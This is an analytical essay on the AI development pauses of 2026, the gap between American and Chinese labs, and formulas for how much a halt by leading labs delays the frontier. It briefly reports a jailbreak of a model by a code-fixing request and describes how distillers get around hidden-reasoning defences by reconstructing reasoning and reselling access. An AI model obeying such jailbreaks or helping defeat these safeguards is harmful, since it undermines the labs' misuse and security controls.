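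Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' index, one point more than its predecessor Carbon, and came third behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. Google must have done most of the work on Argon before it could take advantage of OpenAI's pause, since pre-training can take months and Argon appeared ten days after the pause began.

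The White House stopped a leader much more abruptly in June. On a Friday afternoon it imposed export controls that shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and by Monday Anthropic's staff were in Washington trying to get the decision reversed. The government cited a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. According to *AI #173*, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to fix some code, and older models easily found the same weaknesses. The order applied to finished models, whereas a halt on training would leave those on sale. If a government stopped the leaders this way, followers would lose access to the leaders' latest models as well as any new ones, so they would have much less to copy while they caught up.

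### Whether the frontier left its trend

On 19 August, the commentator Siegler wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) that the frontier looked "sort of paused". Fifteen days later, GPT-6 Astra came out and set a new ECI record.

The ECI shows no sign of a slowdown over the summer. The best score rose from 161.7 on 1 May to 166 on 3 September, a rate of nearly 13 points a year. The trend since September 2024 is 14 points a year, and a difference that small is not meaningful over four months.

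The index could hardly have shown an effect anyway, even if a pause had set the whole frontier back by its full length. At 14 points a year, the frontier gains about half a point in two weeks and about 1.6 points in six, while the 90% interval for Fable 5's score alone is 6.5 points wide.

The latest ECI records date from September, so they are also too early to reflect OpenAI's September pause or Anthropic's delay. Artificial Analysis' index has newer scores, but the company recently changed its methods, according to Tom's Hardware, so its November scores can't simply be added to the earlier trend.

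A change of leader would also be weak evidence of the pause's effect. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was the top public model on Artificial Analysis' index by late November, after OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But the leading companies often overtake each other, so Anthropic might well have taken first place even if OpenAI had not paused.

### Why these pauses test so little

All the pauses so far have been short compared with the time it takes to make a model. The companies released models during or just after their pauses because they had finished most of the training earlier. Because of the same lag, Anthropic's delay may not affect customers until months after January, when the next generation of models arrives later than it would have. By then, other things will have changed too.

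Much of the research also went on. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in the notes to his essay that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay, though by no means all of it. This exception could be large, since OpenAI used less than a tenth of its R&D compute in 2024 for the final training runs of the models it released. If Anthropic divides its compute in a similar way, it can postpone one big run, still do most of its experiments, and start the run in January using what it learned from them.

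Some of Anthropic's other steps may slow it more than the delay does. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models), and is now moving more than 100 others. Together they are perhaps 5% of its roughly 3,000 technical employees, but they must be a larger share of the people who improve its models, and they include some of the most senior.

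Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Unlike a postponed run, this delay recurs with every generation. About ten weeks separated Fable 5.1 from Fable 5.2, so the wait would take up a fifth of the time between versions. The actual loss is much smaller because researchers can keep using the previous model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for significantly more powerful models. If that rule had applied to each new Fable, Anthropic's researchers would nearly always have been working one version behind the latest.

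Some readers doubt there is any delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement on LessWrong, where one commenter asks whether Anthropic has just finished pre-training one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later training anyway. Another replies that someone inside would expose a fake pause. Amodei says the run was due to start in November. Even if he is right, Anthropic could have lost less than six weeks if it had useful work for the same chips in the meantime.

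Anthropic also hasn't stopped releasing models for long. Amodei wrote that it had recently delayed some launches by pausing the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Fable and Mythos. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic also limited internal use of one frontier model. This kind of restriction could slow research more than a late release, since the company uses its best models to build the next ones.

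Meanwhile, development was speeding up for other reasons. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimates that the company is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thinks AI itself is much of the reason. A company that works at twice its old speed but stops for six weeks still makes about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did before, so anyone who looked only at its yearly progress would miss the effect of the pause.

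Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This weakens the worry that shareholders would punish any company that slowed down, but a six-week delay costs a company little compared with a real halt. The rise may also have had another cause. Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption, which the company had not confirmed.

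Also, no leading company had to respond to a competitor that stayed paused. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal for flexible limits on how far AI may surpass humans. It would require companies to show that they could control the risks of each level of capability before moving to the next. This was a policy proposal rather than a pause, and OpenAI had been training again since 1 October.

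### What followers have lost

Amodei wants to combine restraint at home with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote access to data centres, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Parts of this were already happening by autumn. Measures that cut followers off should set them back if they depend on the leaders, even while the leaders keep working. Such measures should matter little if followers would do nearly as well alone, except where they take away chips.

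The measures against distillation aim mainly to protect the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which is valuable training material. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the full reasoning, look for request patterns that suggest data extraction, and check any reasoning that customers send back. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic claims, on early evidence, that these measures have cut the data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. OpenAI's figure covers only its testers' attempts to recover hidden reasoning, whose success rate fell from 54% to less than 1%.

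Both figures come from the companies that built the defences. Even if they are correct, a 99% cut may leave a useful amount of data. One per cent of the 180 million messages in Anthropic's September account is 1.8 million, or 18 to 45 billion tokens at the message lengths Lambert assumed for the earlier cases. That is at least four times what DeepSeek used in its experiment with R1. A student model would learn less from each token without Claude's reasoning, but the percentage alone is a poor guide to how much the followers have lost.

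Anthropic expects attackers to get around the safeguards. Grey-market services in China resell access to Claude through computers abroad, and some also sell their customers' requests and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have shown that a model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved substantially when trained on these reconstructions.

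Programming is particularly hard to protect. When Claude repairs a program, most of its actions, such as editing files and running tests, take place on the customer's machine, where the customer can record them. A Chinese developer can train on these actions without seeing Claude's reasoning. In mathematics, by contrast, the visible answer may be a single number, and nearly everything worth learning is in the reasoning.

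The restrictions on chips are easier to describe but no better documented. According to Tom's Hardware, the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on how data centres rent computing capacity to Chinese companies after a scandal involving Nvidia and the company Megaspeed. Citing Bloomberg, it reports that Asia now has spare capacity as a result. This is fairly good evidence that the rules reduced renting, because a chip shortage had been pushing up rental prices elsewhere and data centres would normally have had little trouble finding customers.

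### Early signs of a wider gap

Three reports, all cited second-hand from the same Tom's Hardware article, suggest that the followers are already affected.

The most specific claim concerns Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, which has allegedly postponed model releases because it can get fewer advanced chips. Tom's Hardware attributes this to Reuters, a reliable source for such a claim, but the summary doesn't include the models' names or the length of the delay. Even if the claim is entirely correct, it is about chips and is not evidence that Zhipu depends on the leaders' research.

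The report about DeepSeek bears more directly on dependence. The Information, a technology publication, reportedly found that DeepSeek now has a problem because the leading developers hide their models' reasoning. This fits poorly with Anthropic's February account that DeepSeek had made very little use of Claude. DeepSeek may have come to rely more on distillation since then, or it may have been using other companies' models.

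The estimate that the gap could grow to nine months has the weakest support. Tom's Hardware does not report who made it or how. It also applies only if the limits on distillation hold Chinese models back further. Even a nine-month gap would be well within the range that Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 on Artificial Analysis' index, well behind Fable 5.2 at 65 and also behind models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Part of this gap comes from a change in measurement, because the index has added benchmarks on which Chinese models do relatively badly, including one that measures how often a model makes things up.

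If the gap had already widened by early December, a shortage of rented chips would be a likelier cause than the loss of distillation. Anthropic described its stronger defences against distillation in October. A follower needs perhaps three months to train a new model, so most of the models it had released by early December would have learned from data it collected before October. A chip shortage could delay a release almost at once.

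### Rival explanations

The gap may be widening because the leaders have sped up. Of the two usual measures, the gap in points grows as soon as the leaders accelerate. The gap in months grows only later, because it measures how long ago the leaders were at the followers' current level.

Suppose, for illustration, that followers are seven months behind and the leaders doubled their speed in July 2026. If the followers' speed stayed the same, in December they would be where the leaders were in May, still seven months back. Only in February 2027 would they reach the stretch that the leaders covered at double speed, and only then would the gap in months begin to grow. So a gap of nine months before February would point to followers that had slowed down, or at least released their models later, whereas the present gap of 18 points on Artificial Analysis' index is consistent with followers that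 haven't slowed at all. (If the leaders' acceleration began earlier, as METR's comparison with the previous year allows, the date moves forward too.)

Separating the effect of losing chips from the effect of losing distillation is harder, because both restrictions tightened in the same few months. The formula that relates lag to compute implies that losing a third of their chips would put Chinese developers about two months further behind. Losing a third of the 6.5 months that the Institute for Progress attributes to distillation would do the same. Either loss would widen a seven-month gap to about nine months, so the size of the gap can't show which restriction widened it.

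The leaders may also have chosen to slow down because the followers were weaker. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI worry less about being caught now that distillation is harder and AI is speeding up their own research. This is a guess about motives, but if he is right, the gap between leaders and followers is part of the reason for a leader's pause, so a wide gap during the pause doesn't prove that followers stall when a leader stops.

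Differences between subjects and companies would be more informative than the overall gap. Hiding the leaders' reasoning should slow followers more in mathematics than in programming, where the leaders' actions remain visible, while a shortage of chips should slow them in both. ByteDance, which reportedly doesn't distil its rivals' models, should lose little from the new defences against distillation. If it keeps up with the leaders while Alibaba and MiniMax fall behind, distillation probably helped those two companies considerably. If all three fall behind together, a shortage of chips or some other shared factor is the more likely cause.

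## Calculations and scenarios of a halt by the leaders alone

The AI pauses of 2026 were too short to show how fast followers advance on their own. A simple calculation can show how much the effect of a halt by the leaders depends on that speed, though it can't estimate the speed itself.

### A formula for the delay

We measure progress in months at the leaders' pace before the halt, so the world's best model normally advances by one month every month. Suppose all the leaders stop on the same day, with the followers $g$ months behind.

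1. The followers close the gap at a pace $c$, which takes them $g/c$ months. Until then, the world's best model is still one that the leaders had already built.
2. The followers then move the frontier forward at their independent pace $s$. After a halt of $T$ months, they have had $T - g/c$ months to do this and have added $s(T - g/c)$ months of progress.
3. Without the halt, the frontier would have advanced by $T$ months.

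The delay $D$ is the difference between the last two amounts:

$$D = T - s\left(T - \frac{g}{c}\right)$$

This holds once the followers have drawn level. Before that, the frontier stands still and the delay equals the length of the halt.

If the gap is seven months, Epoch AI's average for China since 2023, and followers close it at the leaders' old pace ($c = 1$), they draw level after 7 months and have 17 months left in a two-year halt. If their independent pace is then 0.5, they add 8.5 months of progress, and the world's best model is 15.5 months behind where it would have been without the halt. If their independent pace is 1, the delay is 7 months. If the leaders' chips and staff move to the followers and raise that pace to 1.2, the delay is 3.6 months.

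| Independent pace | Delay after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.5 months | 18.9 months | 27.3 months |
| 0.5 | 9.5 months | 15.5 months | 21.5 months |
| 1 | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 3.6 months | 1.2 months |

The leaders lose their lead after seven months in every row, so that timing doesn't help in choosing between the rows. In the last row, the delay disappears after three and a half years, and from then on the world has better models than it would have had without a halt. This outcome requires followers to be permanently faster than the leaders were.

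The formula also implies that the early months of a halt are worth more than the later ones. Each of the first seven months delays the frontier by a full month, whatever the followers' independent pace. Each later month adds only $1 - s$ months, which is half a month if $s$ is 0.5 and nothing if it is 1. Leaders who stopped for seven months and then resumed at their old speed would therefore delay the field by the whole seven months and restart level with the followers. (They might go faster than before at first, since they would have more chips and a stock of untried ideas.)

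A two-year delay in progress does not necessarily delay a particular capability by two years. A model that the leaders would have built one year into the halt arrives after $g/c + 12/s$ months. With an independent pace of 0.5, it arrives after 31 months, which is 19 months late, while with a pace of 1 it is 7 months late.

The delay depends less on how fast followers catch up than on the independent pace. With an independent pace of 0.5, the delay after two years is 15.5 months if followers close the gap at the leaders' old pace. If they close it at 1.5 times that pace, they draw level in less than five months and the delay falls to 14.3 months. At 0.7 times that pace, they need ten months and the delay rises to 17. The studies of algorithmic efficiency are consistent with an independent pace anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, and across that range the delay after two years falls from 20.6 months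 to 8.7.

### When the pace changes

Followers are unlikely to keep the same pace for years. If their pace varies, $s$ in the formula is their average pace since they caught up with the leaders, and very different histories can have the same average.

Suppose the followers' pace starts at 0.3 and rises steadily to 1 over two years, because they get more chips and build up their own research. In a second case, it starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0.3 over the same period, because they use up ideas the leaders left behind. The pace averages 0.65 in both cases, so both delays are 13 months after two years. If the final pace then persists, the first delay stays at 13 months, while the second passes 21 months a year later. The studies of other fields give some support to the first case, since losses there came quickly and newcomers' gains took years.

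Losing the leaders might also set followers back once without slowing them for good. If followers draw level, spend 6.5 months finding data suppliers and trying out their own ideas, and then advance at the leaders' old pace, the delay rises to 13.5 months and stays there. (The 6.5 months is the Institute for Progress' estimate of what distillation is worth to Chinese labs, used here only as a number of plausible size.) If they instead advance at half the old pace after drawing level, without stalling, the delay also reaches 13.5 months in month 20 of the halt, but it grows to 27.5 months after four years. An observer in month 20 couldn't tell the two cases apart from the size of the delay alone, but knowing how fast the followers were improving at that point would help a lot.

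Without a halt, the leaders might also have sped up. METR thinks Anthropic has been improving its models' abilities about twice as fast as a year earlier. Suppose a halt begins just as all the leaders are about to double their speed, and the followers advance at the leaders' old pace throughout. In two years the followers move the frontier forward by 17 months of progress, measured at that old pace, but the leaders would have moved it forward by 48. The leaders would have covered the missing 31 months in 15.5 months at their new speed, so the halt delays the field by 15.5 months, compared with 7 if the leaders' speed had stayed the same. The delay would be shorter if the followers sped up as well, which they might, because they can also use AI in their research.

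### How many companies stop

The independent pace can be calculated from an estimate made for a different purpose. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. Because research doesn't divide neatly into parallel tasks, Parrack thinks this advantage might make the American lab only about 1.9 times as fast when both labs have equally capable models.

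The estimate assumes equal capability, which followers reach on the day they catch up with the leaders. Its inverse gives a Chinese follower an independent pace of 1/1.9, or 0.53. The estimate also implies that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, since the square root of 3.5 is close to 1.9. Parrack doesn't claim that this rule applies to other developers, but applying it to them allows a comparison of three halts. The gaps below come from Epoch AI's capability index after the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the compute figures are Epoch AI's for the end of 2025.

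| Who stops | Gap | Developer that sets the pace | Its compute, relative to OpenAI's | Independent pace | Delay after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 months | Anthropic | 68% | 0.82 | 6 months |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 7 months | Meta | 57% | 0.75 | 11 months |
| These three, Meta and SpaceXAI | 7 months | A leading Chinese lab | 29% | 0.53 | 15 months |

The first row probably overstates the delay. Anthropic has been gaining on the index faster than OpenAI with fewer chips, so an independent pace of 1 seems more accurate, which would make the delay only 1.7 months. A delay that short fits Anthropic's claim that one company's pause mainly changes which company leads. Anthropic's faster gains also cast doubt on the square-root rule, which puts the two leading companies in the wrong order.

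Adding Meta and SpaceXAI to the halt doesn't change the gap, since Kimi K3 was already ahead of their models. It would still slow the field, by about four more months over two years, because the developers left outside would have fewer chips with which to go further. (Meta also starts slightly behind Kimi K3, which could add about a month to the second row.)

These paces could go up or down. If Meta took over a tenth of the compute that the three leaders had used for research, its pace would rise to about 0.85 and the delay would fall to less than ten months. To reach a pace of 1.2, Meta would need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, two and a half times what its lab had. That seems possible only if the leaders gave up a large part of their chips or chipmakers sold Meta many of the chips the leaders no longer bought.

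However, the rule compares the follower with a leader whose compute keeps growing. OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute every year. If Meta only doubled its own, after one year it would have 29% of what OpenAI would have had without a halt, the same relative position as the Chinese lab in the table. A comparison with OpenAI alone also leaves out that several leaders sped up the frontier by learning from one another.

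The result in the third row depends heavily on the compute ratio chosen. The Institute for Progress estimates that American labs have 16 times as much compute, which would lower the Chinese pace to 0.25 and raise the delay to almost 20 months. But companies outside China could also continue frontier development if five labs halted. Amazon and Microsoft own many of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, and either could build up its own lab, though new labs have taken from ten months to three years to produce a competitive model.

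### When the leaders slow down instead

Most published positions concern *pacing*, in which the leaders continue more slowly. The same arithmetic covers this case. If the leaders move at a fraction $p$ of their old pace and the followers at $c$, the gap shrinks by $c - p$ months each month and closes after $g/(c - p)$ months. By then, the leaders have given up $1 - p$ months of progress for every month that has passed, so the frontier's delay is

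$$D = \frac{(1 - p)\,g}{c - p}$$

If the followers keep their old speed, $c$ is 1 and the delay is $g$, however much the leaders slow down. Leaders who halve their speed lose a seven-month lead in 14 months and delay the frontier by 7 months. Leaders who slow by a tenth take almost six years to lose the lead, and the delay is still 7 months.

Amodei describes this limit in a passage quoted by Qian, writing that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes. If they slow by more than that, Chinese developers who aren't pacing themselves pull ahead. His claim doesn't assume that the field would keep its old speed afterwards. Yet Amodei also hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, which is longer than a lead of seven or even nine months. He therefore wants to make the lead as large as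 possible and also seek coordination with China.

The limit is looser if the followers slow down too. The next table covers a scenario in which the leaders start with a seven-month lead and halve their speed.

| Followers' pace | Time until they draw level | Delay to the frontier by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 months | 7 months |
| 0.9 | 17.5 months | 9 months |
| 0.75 | 28 months | 14 months |
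| 0.5 | Never | Keeps growing |

The leaders would gain a full year this way if the followers slowed by only about a fifth. A moderate dependence on the leaders could therefore double the time Amodei's limit allows, and much of the disagreement about pacing is over whether the followers are that dependent.

The newsletter essay *America First* considers the case in the table's last row. It argues that if Chinese progress closely follows American progress, slowing American models might be enough to slow AI everywhere, without a treaty. The essay concedes that this is speculation and says it would help to measure how much of any new model from outside the United States derives from the public capabilities of American ones. Of the positions discussed here, this one addresses the speed of the whole field most directly, but it has the least support. Chinese companies run large research programmes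 of their own, so they would be unlikely to slow as much as the leaders.

ChinaTalk also concludes that Chinese labs would slow down to some extent in turn. In one of the two policies it considers, the government limits the leaders' compute or their use of AI in research. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead under this policy but probably not all of it, partly because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the one before. A lab that gives up half of its compute therefore loses less than half of its progress. The earlier formula relating compute to lag gives a one-time setback of 3.3 months for that lab. The setback is 6.7 months, nearly the entire lead over China, for a lab that gives up three-quarters of its compute.

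In the other policy, the leaders develop models at full speed but wait longer before releasing them. If Chinese labs gain about six months from copying American models, and American labs hold each model back for another six, the Chinese labs go without roughly six months of new models to copy, so the balance between the two countries may hardly change. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because the leaders' internal capabilities grow as fast as ever. The delay also limits only what followers learn from released models, not what they learn from employees who change jobs or hackers who steal research notes.

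ChinaTalk concludes from these answers that the United States could regulate on its own and probably stay ahead. Neither policy is a halt, and under a halt the leaders would produce nothing new to withhold.

Parrack's argument that pacing "looks affordable" depends more on chips than on copying. The pacing he considers is a cap on research compute that would still let the leaders sell and run their models. He estimates that an American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with 29% of its own chips and use the rest for safety work and security. He adds that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might not lose any time.

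His comparison assumes the labs are equally capable, which is its weak point. As long as Chinese labs are behind, they can move faster by building on the leaders' work, and they have been matching the leaders' full speed on far fewer chips. If they kept doing so, an American lab that slowed to the Chinese lab's unaided speed would lose a seven-month lead in about 15 months. After that, the two would advance side by side.

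Parrack thinks the United States could accept parity because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China and could run about nine times as many AI workers. If China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left over as China. This argument is about national power and has little to do with the speed of the field. It partly applies to a halt, since leaders who had stopped training could still run their existing models on all those chips. But once followers had moved ahead, the leaders' larger workforce would consist of older models.

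### What partial measures add up to

The formula assumes that the leaders stop all research that improves their models. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates what happens when they stop only part of it. He works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and uses its model of how AI speeds up AI research.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
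|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before a new model may help build the next one | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. They are based on the wait applying throughout the period in which AI takes over its own development. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

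Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. If all the leaders had stopped everything for six weeks, the formula would have given a delay of the full six weeks. Most of the difference comes from research, which continues when only large training runs are halted.

Lifland's main objection to Amodei concerns the American lead over China. He believes the lead is far shorter than the many years of slowdown needed to make the risk very small. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if that failed, and then go as slowly as possible without losing to China.

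A porous halt could in principle delay the frontier by years without any agreement. If the followers started seven months behind, caught up in seven months and then advanced at half the old pace, the frontier would be three years behind where it would otherwise have been after about five and a half years. But the followers would have led for nearly five of those years, and Lifland wants the time for safety research before anyone builds dangerous systems.

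Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, recommend preparing for a slowdown without committing to one. They want governments to define in advance when automated AI research becomes too dangerous, and then to give companies reasons to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They would also extend the American lead to gain time. If the leaders halt completely, an extra month of lead adds a whole month to the delay if followers advance at the leaders' old pace, but only half a month if they advance at half that pace. In the second case, slowing the followers does more. Cutting their pace from 0.5 to 0.4 of the leaders' old pace, for instance by restricting their chips, adds 1.7 months to the delay over two years.

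### Arguments about who is ahead

David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, told Fox Business in June that America was only six to nine months ahead of China and that every month counted (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). He was arguing against overregulation, not against a halt. If Chinese developers keep their speed, he is right that each month matters for who leads. Each month matters much less for the speed of the field. If followers move at half the old pace, the delay after two years is 15 months with a six-month lead and 16.5 months with a nine-month lead.

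In September Sacks seemed to change his mind. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reports that he told OpenAI and Anthropic to "go ahead and pace the frontier. You are the ones setting it." He added that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it. This assumes that the two companies determine how fast the frontier moves. Yet Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports that the following Monday he said of China, "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead."

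On the index in early September, a complete stop by OpenAI and Anthropic would have given China a chance to take the lead about as soon as a stop by every American lab. Sacks could answer that a voluntary slowdown by two companies is very different from a pause in all American development, and the two cases would have differed later, because Google, Meta and SpaceXAI could have competed with the Chinese labs for first place. If "race ahead" means that China would take the lead, the claim is plausible for a long halt. If it means that Chinese labs would advance faster than the American leaders had been, they would need an independent pace above 1, and Sacks offered no evidence for that.

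Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) argues that a model's quality depends mainly on the compute used to train it, and that most advances in method soon spread to the other country or get stolen. America's advantage in chips would then preserve its lead even if safety rules slowed it a little. That advantage wouldn't preserve the lead in a halt, when the chips would be idle. But a halt would also leave followers without new methods from the leaders, who would have stopped developing them.

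Qian doubts that a lead of any particular number of months would be enough. In Washington, several people told her that stricter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make them more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead would be far enough, none of them had a clear answer. She thinks the real obstacle is anxiety about China, which people justify with claims about its talent, electricity and data.

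Qian finds those claims weak, though they would be reasons to expect a high independent pace if they were right. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips and memory to turn the extra power into useful compute. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the web's content, so labs in both countries pre-train on much the same material, most of it Western. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, and Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much.

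A halt would weaken Qian's argument about talent the most. She argues that American labs attract researchers partly because they have plentiful compute and offer the chance to see frontier research up close. A lab that had stopped training would offer less of both, leaving salary as the main reason to stay.
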